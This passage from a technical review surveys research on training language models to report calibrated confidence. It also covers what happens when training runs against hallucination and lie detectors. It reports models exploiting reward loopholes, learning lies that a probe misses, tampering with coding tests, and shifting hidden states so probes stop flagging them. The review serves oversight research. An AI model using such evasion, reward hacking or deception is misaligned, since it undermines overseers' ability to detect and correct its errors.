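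The Brier score also rewards telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30 percent chance on the rest. If it states 0.6 confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its score averages −0.24 per question. If it states 0.9 and 0.3 where they apply, it is still perfectly calibrated, and its score averages −0.15. In theory, then, optimization can improve the confidence signal as well as damage it.

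### Why the Brier score needs a reward for correctness

Because a model controls its answers as well as its stated confidence, it can earn the highest possible Brier reward, zero, by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward on a large set of mathematics problems. The model got 0.03 percent of the easiest test problems right, compared with 95 percent after training on correctness alone.

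Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

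Giving the Brier term too much weight can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. If the term has weight $k$, a model that honestly reports its probability of being correct, $p$, has an expected reward of $(1-k)p+kp^2$. With $k=2$, this is negative whenever $p$ is between zero and one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of zero. When Tan and colleagues tried this weight on a version of HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21 to 10 percent. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another, so a model doesn't always learn to exploit the reward this way. With $k=1$, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

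In some of the failed runs, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. That stated confidence is accurate, but if all ten sampled answers are "Unknown", semantic entropy is also zero, which normally indicates high confidence.

RLCR's reward is closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Tan and colleagues show that adding up the points from such tests over a range of targets gives a reward without the loophole. A model that states confidence $q$ answers at every target $t$ below $q$ and abstains at every target above it. If each target has weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

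$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong answer loses $\int_0^q 2t\,dt=q^2$. These are exactly the RLCR rewards.

### What RLCR improves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so the model often lacked evidence. The model had to reason, answer, analyse what might be wrong and then state its confidence. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had linked to overconfidence.

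On HotpotQA, RLCR's accuracy was 62.1 percent, against 63.0 percent for a model trained only on correctness. The calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.03, against 0.37 for the correctness-only model, and its AUROC was 0.69, against 0.50. RLCR also improved stated confidence on subjects it hadn't trained on. Across six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, its calibration error was 0.21, against 0.46 for the correctness-only model and 0.40 for the untrained model. Its AUROC was 0.68, against 0.50 for the correctness-only model and 0.54 for the untrained model.

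Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis left its error at 0.34. On new subjects, the RLCR model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

The results for token probabilities are less favourable to RLCR. Damani and colleagues took the model trained only on correctness and averaged the probabilities it gave to its answer tokens. On HotpotQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. Its calibration error was 0.36, but an operator with labelled answers could correct much of that. On the six other datasets, the score's AUROC was 0.60, worse than RLCR's 0.68.

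When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, answer-token probability had an AUROC of only 0.52 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.67 for RLCR's stated confidence. Their explanation is that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so when it writes that answer, it assigns the tokens probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

These token probabilities come from the ordinary model, so they don't show how RLCR affected the logits. In a separate test, the researchers used the RLCR model's likelihoods to choose among several sampled answers. Votes weighted by stated confidence were more accurate than votes weighted by likelihood. The test didn't include a comparison with the model before training, so it doesn't show whether the likelihoods had become more or less informative.

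The RLCR experiments trained for a single pass through the data, so these results also don't show what happens in a much longer run. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward such as RLCR's makes accuracy and calibration conflict. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, stating 0.9 confidence when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.85, well above its 50% accuracy. One way to lower that average is to give more wrong answers, because the model states lower confidence with them.

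Their proof makes this general. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to an answer, and let $\ell$ be the calibration loss. The inner product of the gradients for accuracy and calibration, in a geometry suited to probability distributions, is

$$-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\,\text{Conf}}\;\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

where Conf is average confidence. For an overconfident model, the derivative is positive. If right answers also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive too, so the product is negative and the gradients point in opposing directions.

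However, the proof treats accuracy as a constant when it differentiates the calibration loss. In the example, raising the share of right answers from 50 to 60 percent raises average confidence only from 0.85 to 0.86. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26, so the more accurate model is also better calibrated. The gap shrinks whenever probability moves from wrong answers to right ones without changing the confidence attached to each, unless every right answer has confidence 1 and every wrong one has 0.

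RLCR's reward never favours a wrong answer over a right one. A right answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on the stated confidence, and a wrong one earns between −1 and 0. The model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating the chance that it is right. Any conflict between these two tasks would therefore have to come from noisy updates or from parameters that serve both.

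Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), in which the model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward for confidence applies only to the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence number combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers in the group.

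They compared several methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy and calibration error averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and AUROC averaged over three of them (MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). CCGSPG also adjusts GRPO's updates, using confidence calculated from token probabilities.

| Training | Confidence read from | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated number | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.62 |
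| None | Token probabilities | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.76 |
| GRPO | Stated number | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.53 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.73 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 56.5 | 0.139 | 0.74 |
| DCPO | Stated number | 60.8 | 0.128 | 0.91 |
| CCGSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6 | 0.230 | 0.83 |

DCPO's main result, a drop in calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, is for stated confidence. Before training, the model's token probabilities were already better calibrated than its stated confidence, with an error of 0.311, and had a much higher AUROC. Ordinary GRPO lowered the AUROC of the token probabilities only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.73, while the AUROC of stated confidence fell nearly to chance. On these benchmarks, about 120 updates of ordinary training preserved most of the signal that a logit-based detector uses.

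The comparison has no row for token probabilities after DCPO, and the method's design gives little reason to expect them to improve. DCPO trains the answer tokens with the same correctness reward as GRPO. That reward does not stop the tokens' probabilities from rising on wrong answers, and the separate confidence reward affects those probabilities only through shared parameters.

DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule either, as Tan and colleagues point out. It uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target. Suppose 60 percent of the answers in a group are right, the model can't tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Always stating 0.6 gives an average error of 0.24, while always stating 0.8 gives 0.20. The model therefore earns more reward by stating 0.8, although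 the true chance of being right is 0.6.

### Retesting on mathematics and other subjects

In a second comparison, reported in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for 160 updates. They tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others made up mostly of factual questions. All the confidence figures below refer to confidence the model stated as a number.

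| Training | Accuracy, math (%) | ECE, math | ECE, other | AUROC, math | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Correctness only | 64.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| DCPO | 64.7 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

RLCR and DCPO both improved stated confidence again, but DCPO lost its advantage in accuracy, and RLCR was slightly ahead. That result is hard to reconcile with a fundamental conflict between accuracy and calibration. Both methods also did much worse outside mathematics. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the RLCR model got 21 percent right, with a calibration error of 0.48.

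Part of the problem is that models use very few confidence values. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their answers, whether right or wrong. Reinforcement learning does not easily correct this. As with whole outputs, the gradient for a confidence value scales with its current probability, so a value that the model almost never writes gets almost no gradient, even if it would be the most accurate one.

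Even after RLCR, the model gave one of three confidence values for 68 percent of its mathematics answers. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on the difficult MinervaMath benchmark than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

During training with RLCR, DCPO and a related method, calibration error fell from around 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. This seems inconsistent with the final benchmark results, where AUROC was higher than before training. One possible reason is that these runs kept only questions with both right and wrong sampled answers, which removed the questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Those are the easiest to rank against each other.

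CalibSFT, the method in the last row of the table, adds a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each sampled answer, it sets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness, then balances the training data so that every target value appears equally often. For wrong answers, it trains the model only on which confidence to state, so the model doesn't learn to copy their reasoning.

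Outside mathematics, CalibSFT lowered RLCR's calibration error from 0.31 to 0.18 but raised its AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.71. Wang, Luo and colleagues also report better calibration when they measured confidence from token probabilities or from agreement between samples. This suggests the benefit may extend beyond the model's stated confidence, but it doesn't show that those measures got better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

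### Rewarding honest token probabilities

A proper scoring rule can also act directly on the logits if the model chooses from a fixed list of options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one such reward. The model picks option $a$ with probability $p_a$ and receives a reward of $c_a-p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for a wrong choice is $-0.9$ if its probability was 0.9, but only $-0.2$ if its probability was 0.2. The reward for a right choice is higher when its probability was lower.

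With the reward held fixed during each update, the expected policy gradient is

$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\log p_a=\sum_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\frac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2$$

The last sum is the Brier score for the whole list, so training lowers it directly. If developers know the right answer to each training question, they can skip the sampling and minimize the score, as in *Narrow Decision Models*. *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would instead make the model overconfident.

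This method comes closest to matching a proper scoring rule to what a logit-based detector reads. It works for multiple-choice questions or for routing a message to one of several departments. Free text has far too many possible answers, so Damani and colleagues ask for a single answer and confidence score.

For longer answers, CCGSPG provides some evidence that training can make token probabilities more informative. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, its token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for GRPO and 0.76 for the untrained model. The gain was large on MATH500 and AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 CCGSPG did no better than the untrained model. Like CAPO, it was tested here on mathematics, using a confidence score close to the one it trains. Its average accuracy was about three percentage points below GRPO's.

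### Making wrong answers vary

Semantic entropy misses an error when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical answers for about 12 percent of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned models to give more varied answers, so that more of these errors would show up as disagreement between answers.

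One method trains a model on several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question. A language model writes the paraphrases, and a judge checks that they all mean the same thing. The training data contain no deliberately wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats every paraphrase as a good answer. A second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the trained model prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list of near-copies.

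This increased semantic entropy overall, but more for wrong answers than for right ones. A plausible explanation is that many different openings still lead to the same fact if the model has learned it, while a different opening can lead to a different answer if the model is guessing.

The table gives AUROC for semantic entropy, averaged over SQuAD, TriviaQA and NQ-Open (questions people asked Google). "Ordinary SFT" is fine-tuning without the paraphrases. The last column compares the untrained model with the one that went through both stages.

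| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | Diverse SFT and DPO | Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.703 | 0.719 | 0.739 | 66.3 → 61.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.770 | 69.3 → 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.743 | 0.775 | 58.8 → 52.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the improvement, and diversity accounts for the rest. With the threshold set to pass 80 percent of correct answers, semantic entropy missed 33.7 percent of errors on NQ-Open before training and 19.0 percent after diverse fine-tuning. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3 to 22.4 percent.

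Lower accuracy on TriviaQA could explain part of this improvement in AUROC. If training turns some right answers into low-confidence wrong ones, those new errors are easy to catch and raise AUROC without making the old errors any easier to find. But the DPO stage on its own left accuracy almost unchanged, and Llama-3-8B still reached an average AUROC of 0.774, so new errors can't explain the whole improvement.

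These gains are for semantic entropy, the detector the method was built to help. A detector based on sequence probability could get worse, because the training spreads a right answer's probability over more wordings. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the results don't cover long answers or step-by-step reasoning.

Li and colleagues also report that semantic entropy from a fine-tuned model can predict errors in the original model's answers. An operator could therefore let the original model answer users and use the fine-tuned copy only to check those answers, which would avoid the loss of accuracy.

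### Turning uncertainty into "I don't know"

Another way to use the signal is to train the model to abstain when its confidence is low. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-3-8B without labelled answers. They sampled ten answers to each training question and computed their semantic entropy. The training target was "I don't know the answer" if the entropy was above a threshold, and the model's own usual answer otherwise.

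To judge the result, they combined errors and missed opportunities in one number. If a model gives $I$ wrong and $C$ right answers to $D$ questions, its accuracy-engagement distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2+(D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

The distance is zero for a perfect model and 0.71 for a model that never answers. For answers in full sentences, training on semantic entropy lowered the distance from the original model's 0.380 to 0.364, or about 4 percent. The paper's headline improvement of 30.1 percent is relative to an earlier abstention method that had made the model worse. For short answers on datasets the model had not trained on, the distance fell from 0.525 to 0.473, or about 10 percent.

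This kind of training isn't evasion, because it reduces errors along with alarms. But it mainly removes errors made when the model is uncertain, which semantic entropy could already catch, so an operator can't count on semantic entropy to catch the remaining errors.

The method may even make the remaining errors more persistent. When a model is confidently wrong, semantic entropy is low, so the method trains it toward its own wrong answer.

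Later work uses rewards instead of fixed labels to teach abstention. Tan and colleagues describe methods based on Kalai and colleagues' penalties, and one that directly rewards a model for giving its lowest confidence to the answers most likely to be wrong. Both kinds require information about which answers are right, so they can penalize a confident error that Tjandra and colleagues' method would reinforce.

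### Using the model's own confidence to teach it facts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, applied a similar idea to longer texts such as biographies. In one version of their method, they broke sampled texts into claims, turned each claim into a question and measured the model's confidence by how consistently it answered. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer texts whose claims had higher confidence.

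This can reduce errors when confident claims tend to be true. But it is another way of rewarding confidence, so it steers the model away from claims a detector would have flagged and favors false claims that have high confidence. The researchers scored the texts before training, so the model can't inflate the scores, but it can still learn the mistakes in them, as it can with fixed majority-vote labels.

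Some later methods use the model's own uncertainty to train the confidence it states. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared several such training targets on Qwen3-8B. They chose one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,700 mathematics questions, so that a question's difficulty gave no clue about which answer was right. On this set, a target based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

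Fine-tuning on that target raised the average AUROC of stated confidence from 0.72 to 0.75 on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where difficulty does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A target based on agreement between sampled answers reduced it to 0.58, although that version used only right answers and trained for half as many updates. The CalibSFT target, which uses correctness labels, raised it to 0.80. In this comparison, training on correctness labels improved the model's stated confidence more than training on its existing confidence did.

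## Training against detectors that read hidden states

Before a language model produces logits, it computes thousands of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers, such as whether the model is writing a false sentence. Several research groups have used probes in training, either to reward good outputs or to penalize bad ones, and then checked whether the model had improved or the probe had just stopped flagging bad outputs. These studies test evasion more directly than the experiments that rewarded confidence, because the researchers could check both the model's behavior and the probe's predictions against labels.

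Probes aren't necessarily more accurate than output confidence to begin with. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in all six models with more than 410 million parameters. Its AUROC was higher by 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B. The probes' advantage was that, in models above about a billion parameters, they worked best before the model had written any of its answer.

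### Rewarding good corrections

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The team trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to repair its own false claims in long factual answers. One probe finds the factual claims in a text, and another estimates the chance that each claim is false. When that chance is high, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so training can't change the states they read for a given text.

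After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself, which is the reduction someone would get by running the trained model without the probes. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the repaired claims. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to the original model, without any training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31 percent.

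The model made about as many factual claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. The reward probes also still worked after training. They selected equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's hidden states or the frozen copy's, although Prasad and colleagues checked this on only one run.

Freezing the scorer can't by itself explain Prasad and colleagues' success, because a frozen scorer failed badly in Intuitor, where the model padded its answers. Prasad and colleagues' probes had learned from labels that a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned after searching the web. The extra ratings also penalized irrelevant text, and a short correction leaves less room for padding than a long solution does.

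The experiment is a weaker test of the probe that flags false claims, because the model was never rewarded for avoiding that probe's flags. On the trained model's text, the probe caught 56 percent of the false claims, and 85 percent of its flags were correct. Prasad and colleagues conclude that improving the corrections was easier for the model than evading the reward probes, but say this could change with more training.

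### When an undetected lie earns more than the truth

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simulated preferences that favor undetected lies over truthful answers. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a false one that contradicts information in the prompt. Language models including GPT-4o wrote the answers. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on Llama's hidden states as it read the answers in 5 percent of the examples, then used the probe to flag suspected lies in the rest. Simulated graders, whose choices Llama learned from, valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the probe caught at −1, and a lie it missed at 2. The setup represents human graders who prefer a pleasant falsehood unless a detector's warning leads someone to check it.

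Suppose the probe catches a share $h$ of the lies, and the model can't tell which ones it will catch. The average value of a lie is then

$$2(1-h) - h = 2 - 3h$$

which exceeds the value of the truth only if $h$ is below one third. Models trained with GRPO nevertheless lied in more than 85 percent of their answers when the hit rate was below about 70 to 75 percent. They must have favored lies that this probe missed more often than average.

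The training algorithm mattered as much as the hit rate. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it gives the model much less information than GRPO does about which lies escape detection. Cundy and Gleave give these results for three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
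| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The KL penalty was the other major influence. With a hit rate of about 70 percent and a weak penalty ($\beta$ below 0.05), around 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. Lying fell towards zero as the penalty got stronger. The penalty mattered much less at a hit rate of about 90 percent, because the graders rarely rewarded a lie. A strong penalty helps here because it keeps the model close to a mostly honest reference model, but it would preserve the lies of a dishonest one.

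In the model that lied 93 percent of the time, almost all the lies scored below the probe's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. An operator could catch these higher-scoring lies by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. The probe read the original model's hidden states throughout, so it missed lies because of their text, not because training had changed the states it read.

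These exact hit rates may not carry over to other settings, because the graders followed a simple formula and the researchers used only one dataset. But the results show that training against the same kind of detector can produce either honesty or evasion.

### Random errors and predictable ones

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied tasks that themselves create an incentive for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three such tasks. In the coding task, the model can interfere with the tests that grade its program. In the medical task, it earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the biography task, it can earn points for invented details. They ran every setup with ten random seeds,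 for 400 steps on the coding and medical tasks and 200 on the biography task.

One experiment compared two realistic detectors on the coding task: a probe trained to recognize deception on unrelated examples, and a judge, which was a larger language model that read the output. An answer that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, and a flagged answer lost 3. In most runs the model still learned to cheat. Its real programming ability ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

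Wong and colleagues then built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or outperformed realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving what the model learned about programming. Their explanation is that random errors contain no pattern for the model to exploit, whereas a real detector tends to miss the same kinds of answer.

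Another possibility is that the realistic detectors caught fewer cheats. The table lists the detectors' error rates from before training as a check on this. The last column is the average penalty for cheating minus the average penalty for an honest answer.

| Detector | Cheating answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Extra penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Judge | 67% | 4% | 1.9 |
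| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |

The 70 percent detector discouraged cheating no more than the probe did on average, and much less than the judge did, so the size of the penalty doesn't explain its results. This supports Wong and colleagues' view that the pattern of errors matters.

But random errors don't remove the incentive to cheat. Wong and colleagues calculate that with the 90 percent detector, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt, which succeeds about 35 percent of the time, earns about 1.25. With the 70 percent detector, they get 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Honest attempts earn more on average only when the detector's accuracy is above roughly 83 percent.

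Four language-model judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it, so initial accuracy was a poor guide to performance during training. Changing the judge after training offers only limited protection, because evasion carried over to other judges. In three runs, the judge used in training lost 43 percent of its accuracy, and three judges not used in training lost between 30 and 34 percent.

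Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs of the same task. This probe suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and when they used new seeds. With new seeds, though, the model's hidden states still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, about as much as with the original probe.

### Penalizing flagged answers or discarding them

A developer can also leave flagged answers out of the update instead of penalizing them. GRPO then updates the model using only the rest of the group. In this invented example, the model gives four answers to one coding problem, and the detector flags one of two cheating answers. The last two columns show the score GRPO assigns to each answer.

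| Answer | Reward before any penalty | GRPO score with a penalty | GRPO score with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 3.5 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Cheating, flagged | 3.5 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Cheating, missed | 3.5 | +1.00 | +0.71 |

Penalizing flagged answers makes the cheating that the detector catches less likely and the cheating that it misses more likely, which trains the model directly on the difference between them. Discarding flagged answers gives the model no feedback on them, but training still rewards the cheating that the detector misses.

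The experiments show the same tradeoff. When Wong and colleagues discarded answers flagged by the probe, the hidden states didn't shift away from it, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Discarding answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

Four of ten runs still ended in cheating even when the true labels were used to discard every successful cheat. In some of the remaining answers, the model had tried to cheat and failed, and in others it had cheated even though its program was correct. Neither kind counted as reward hacking, so both stayed in the training data and kept reinforcing cheating. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend combining discarding with a low threshold, which also removes many of these borderline answers.

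Stronger penalties reduced cheating overall but also tended to shift the hidden states more. In the harshest setup, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program. In that setup, 40 percent of runs collapsed into answers that made no attempt at the problem. Even without a detector, making the problems easier reduced the share of runs that ended in cheating from 100 percent to 60 percent.

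One run shows why a developer should test the detector even when the model behaves well. The probe's threshold was so low that it flagged about 60 percent of answers at the start. The model never learned to cheat, so these were all false alarms, and they fell almost to zero during training. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a saved set of cheating answers, its recall (the share it caught) had fallen from 89 to 48 percent. The run doesn't count as evasion because the model never cheated, but if cheating had started later, the probe would have caught a much smaller share of it than at the start.

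### Hallucination when detail pays

The biography task is the closest of the three to ordinary hallucination detection. The model writes a paragraph about a well-known person and earns points for the number of factual claims, the share that are true and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counts double. After training without a detector, the model filled its biographies with specific details, and the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23 to 11 percent.

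Using a hallucination probe as a simple penalty made no difference. The researchers improved the setup by lowering the threshold, replacing the hardest subjects with easier ones and discarding flagged answers. In tests before training, the probe detected 68 percent of the biographies that counted as hallucinating at this threshold and wrongly flagged 32 percent of the others. Once the model began inventing facts during training, the probe detected only about 30 percent.

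The improved probe setup reduced the share of hallucinating biographies by 9 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the best setup with a judge. Even the 9 points overstate the benefit, because only 11 percent of claims were true with the improved probe, the same as with no detector. That figure was 32 percent with the best judge and 49 percent when the researchers stopped counting detail double.

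Recall may have fallen because inventing facts during training produced kinds of error that were rare in the probe's training data, so the fall alone doesn't show that the model changed its hidden states. The original judge setup also failed, and the judge succeeded only with a more capable model and a lower threshold, so its success doesn't mean that reading text always beats reading hidden states. In the medical task, the improved probe worked about as well as the improved judge. Both reduced the rate at which the model wrongly agreed with patients to the level of training without the loophole.

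Prasad and colleagues also used probes to reduce hallucination in long factual texts, with much better results. The most important difference is probably that the rest of their reward did not favor inventing additional facts, whereas the biography reward did. A probe that misses many errors can still guide training if nothing else rewards those errors.

### Can a plain penalty change the hidden states?

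Researchers disagree about how a model learns to avoid a probe's alarms. It can write different text, or its hidden states can change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. A change in hidden states is more worrying because nobody reading the output would notice it, and it might disable other tools that read the same states. Wong and colleagues measure this change by running the probe on the same text twice, once with the trained model's hidden states and once with the original model's.

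Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects mathematically. If $c$ is the penalty that the probe assigns to a text $y$, and the model being trained also supplies the hidden states, the gradient of the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla c\right]$$

The term with $\nabla\log\pi$ changes how often the model writes each text. The term with $\nabla c$ changes the probe's score for a given text, and it appears only if the developer lets the gradient pass through the probe into the model. A plain reward penalty treats the score as a fixed number, so it omits that term. On this account, a plain penalty does not directly train the model to change its hidden states.

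Wong and colleagues summarize The Obfuscation Atlas, a 2026 paper by Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, as finding that both plain penalties and gradients through the probe can lead to either honesty or evasion. They also cite it as showing that hidden states shift around a probe when training optimizes against the probe directly, and they present their own result as contradicting it. In all their runs with a probe penalty, a plain penalty was enough to shift the hidden states.

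The researchers have good evidence that the penalty contributed to the shift in hidden states. The shift was large at layer 22, where the probe read the model, smaller at layer 18, and absent at layer 9. In two later layers, the scores rose slightly. The shift also grew with the strength of the penalty and disappeared when the researchers discarded flagged answers. General degradation from training would not obviously produce this pattern. The order of events is also informative. The model first cheated in ways the probe already missed, and its hidden states shifted only after cheating had become common.

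Other experiments suggest that a plain penalty often has only a small effect. Fel and colleagues report that the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. When they let the gradient through in a task prone to reward hacking, the original probe got much worse even though the hacking stopped.

Hidden states can also drift when no detector is involved. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a coding reward, and the performance of a probe fitted beforehand fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, its performance fell only to 0.792. A drop in an old probe's performance therefore doesn't by itself show that a penalty caused it.

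The formula and Wong and colleagues' result can both be right. The same parameters determine the text a model writes and its hidden states while writing, so an update that changes one can also change the other. The formula rules out direct training pressure on a fixed text's score, but not this indirect effect. The models' starting points also differed. Wong and colleagues note that earlier experiments, including the Atlas, encouraged reward hacking with prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties, while theirs let it develop during training.

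The dispute affects whether developers should use probes in training at all. Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) that researchers should study the question, because the method could help a great deal with safety. But he isn't sure that using it on the most advanced models would do more good than harm.

### What this suggests about logits

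None of these experiments trained a model against a logit-based detector, so what follows is inference. Logits are probably more vulnerable than hidden states, mainly because reinforcement learning adjusts output probabilities directly and changes hidden states only as a means of doing so.

The formula for the penalty makes this more precise. Suppose the detector flags answers with a low sequence log-probability, so the penalty is $c = -\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The term that a plain penalty leaves out is then

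$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla c\right] = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = -\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. For a probe, leaving this term out removes the direct pressure on its scores. For sequence log-probability, it removes nothing on average, and the plain penalty already applies the full pressure towards higher confidence. The result is exact only for this score, and only when the model trains on its own current samples. Perplexity and token entropy would need a separate calculation.

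Discarding flagged answers would probably protect a logit-based detector less than it protected Wong and colleagues' probe. If a developer discards all the low-confidence answers, the model learns only from the confident ones, and any that earn an above-average reward become even more probable. That is harmless if the reward depends on whether answers are true. If it depends on something else, such as detail, discarding could make the model more confident in errors that the detector had already missed. Simhi and colleagues' tests showed that logit-based detectors miss many confident errors even before this training.

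One advantage of reading logits is that a strong KL penalty limits how far output probabilities can move, whereas hidden states can change while the outputs stay the same. Wong and colleagues used a very weak penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001, so their results provide little evidence about how well a strong one would protect either kind of detector.

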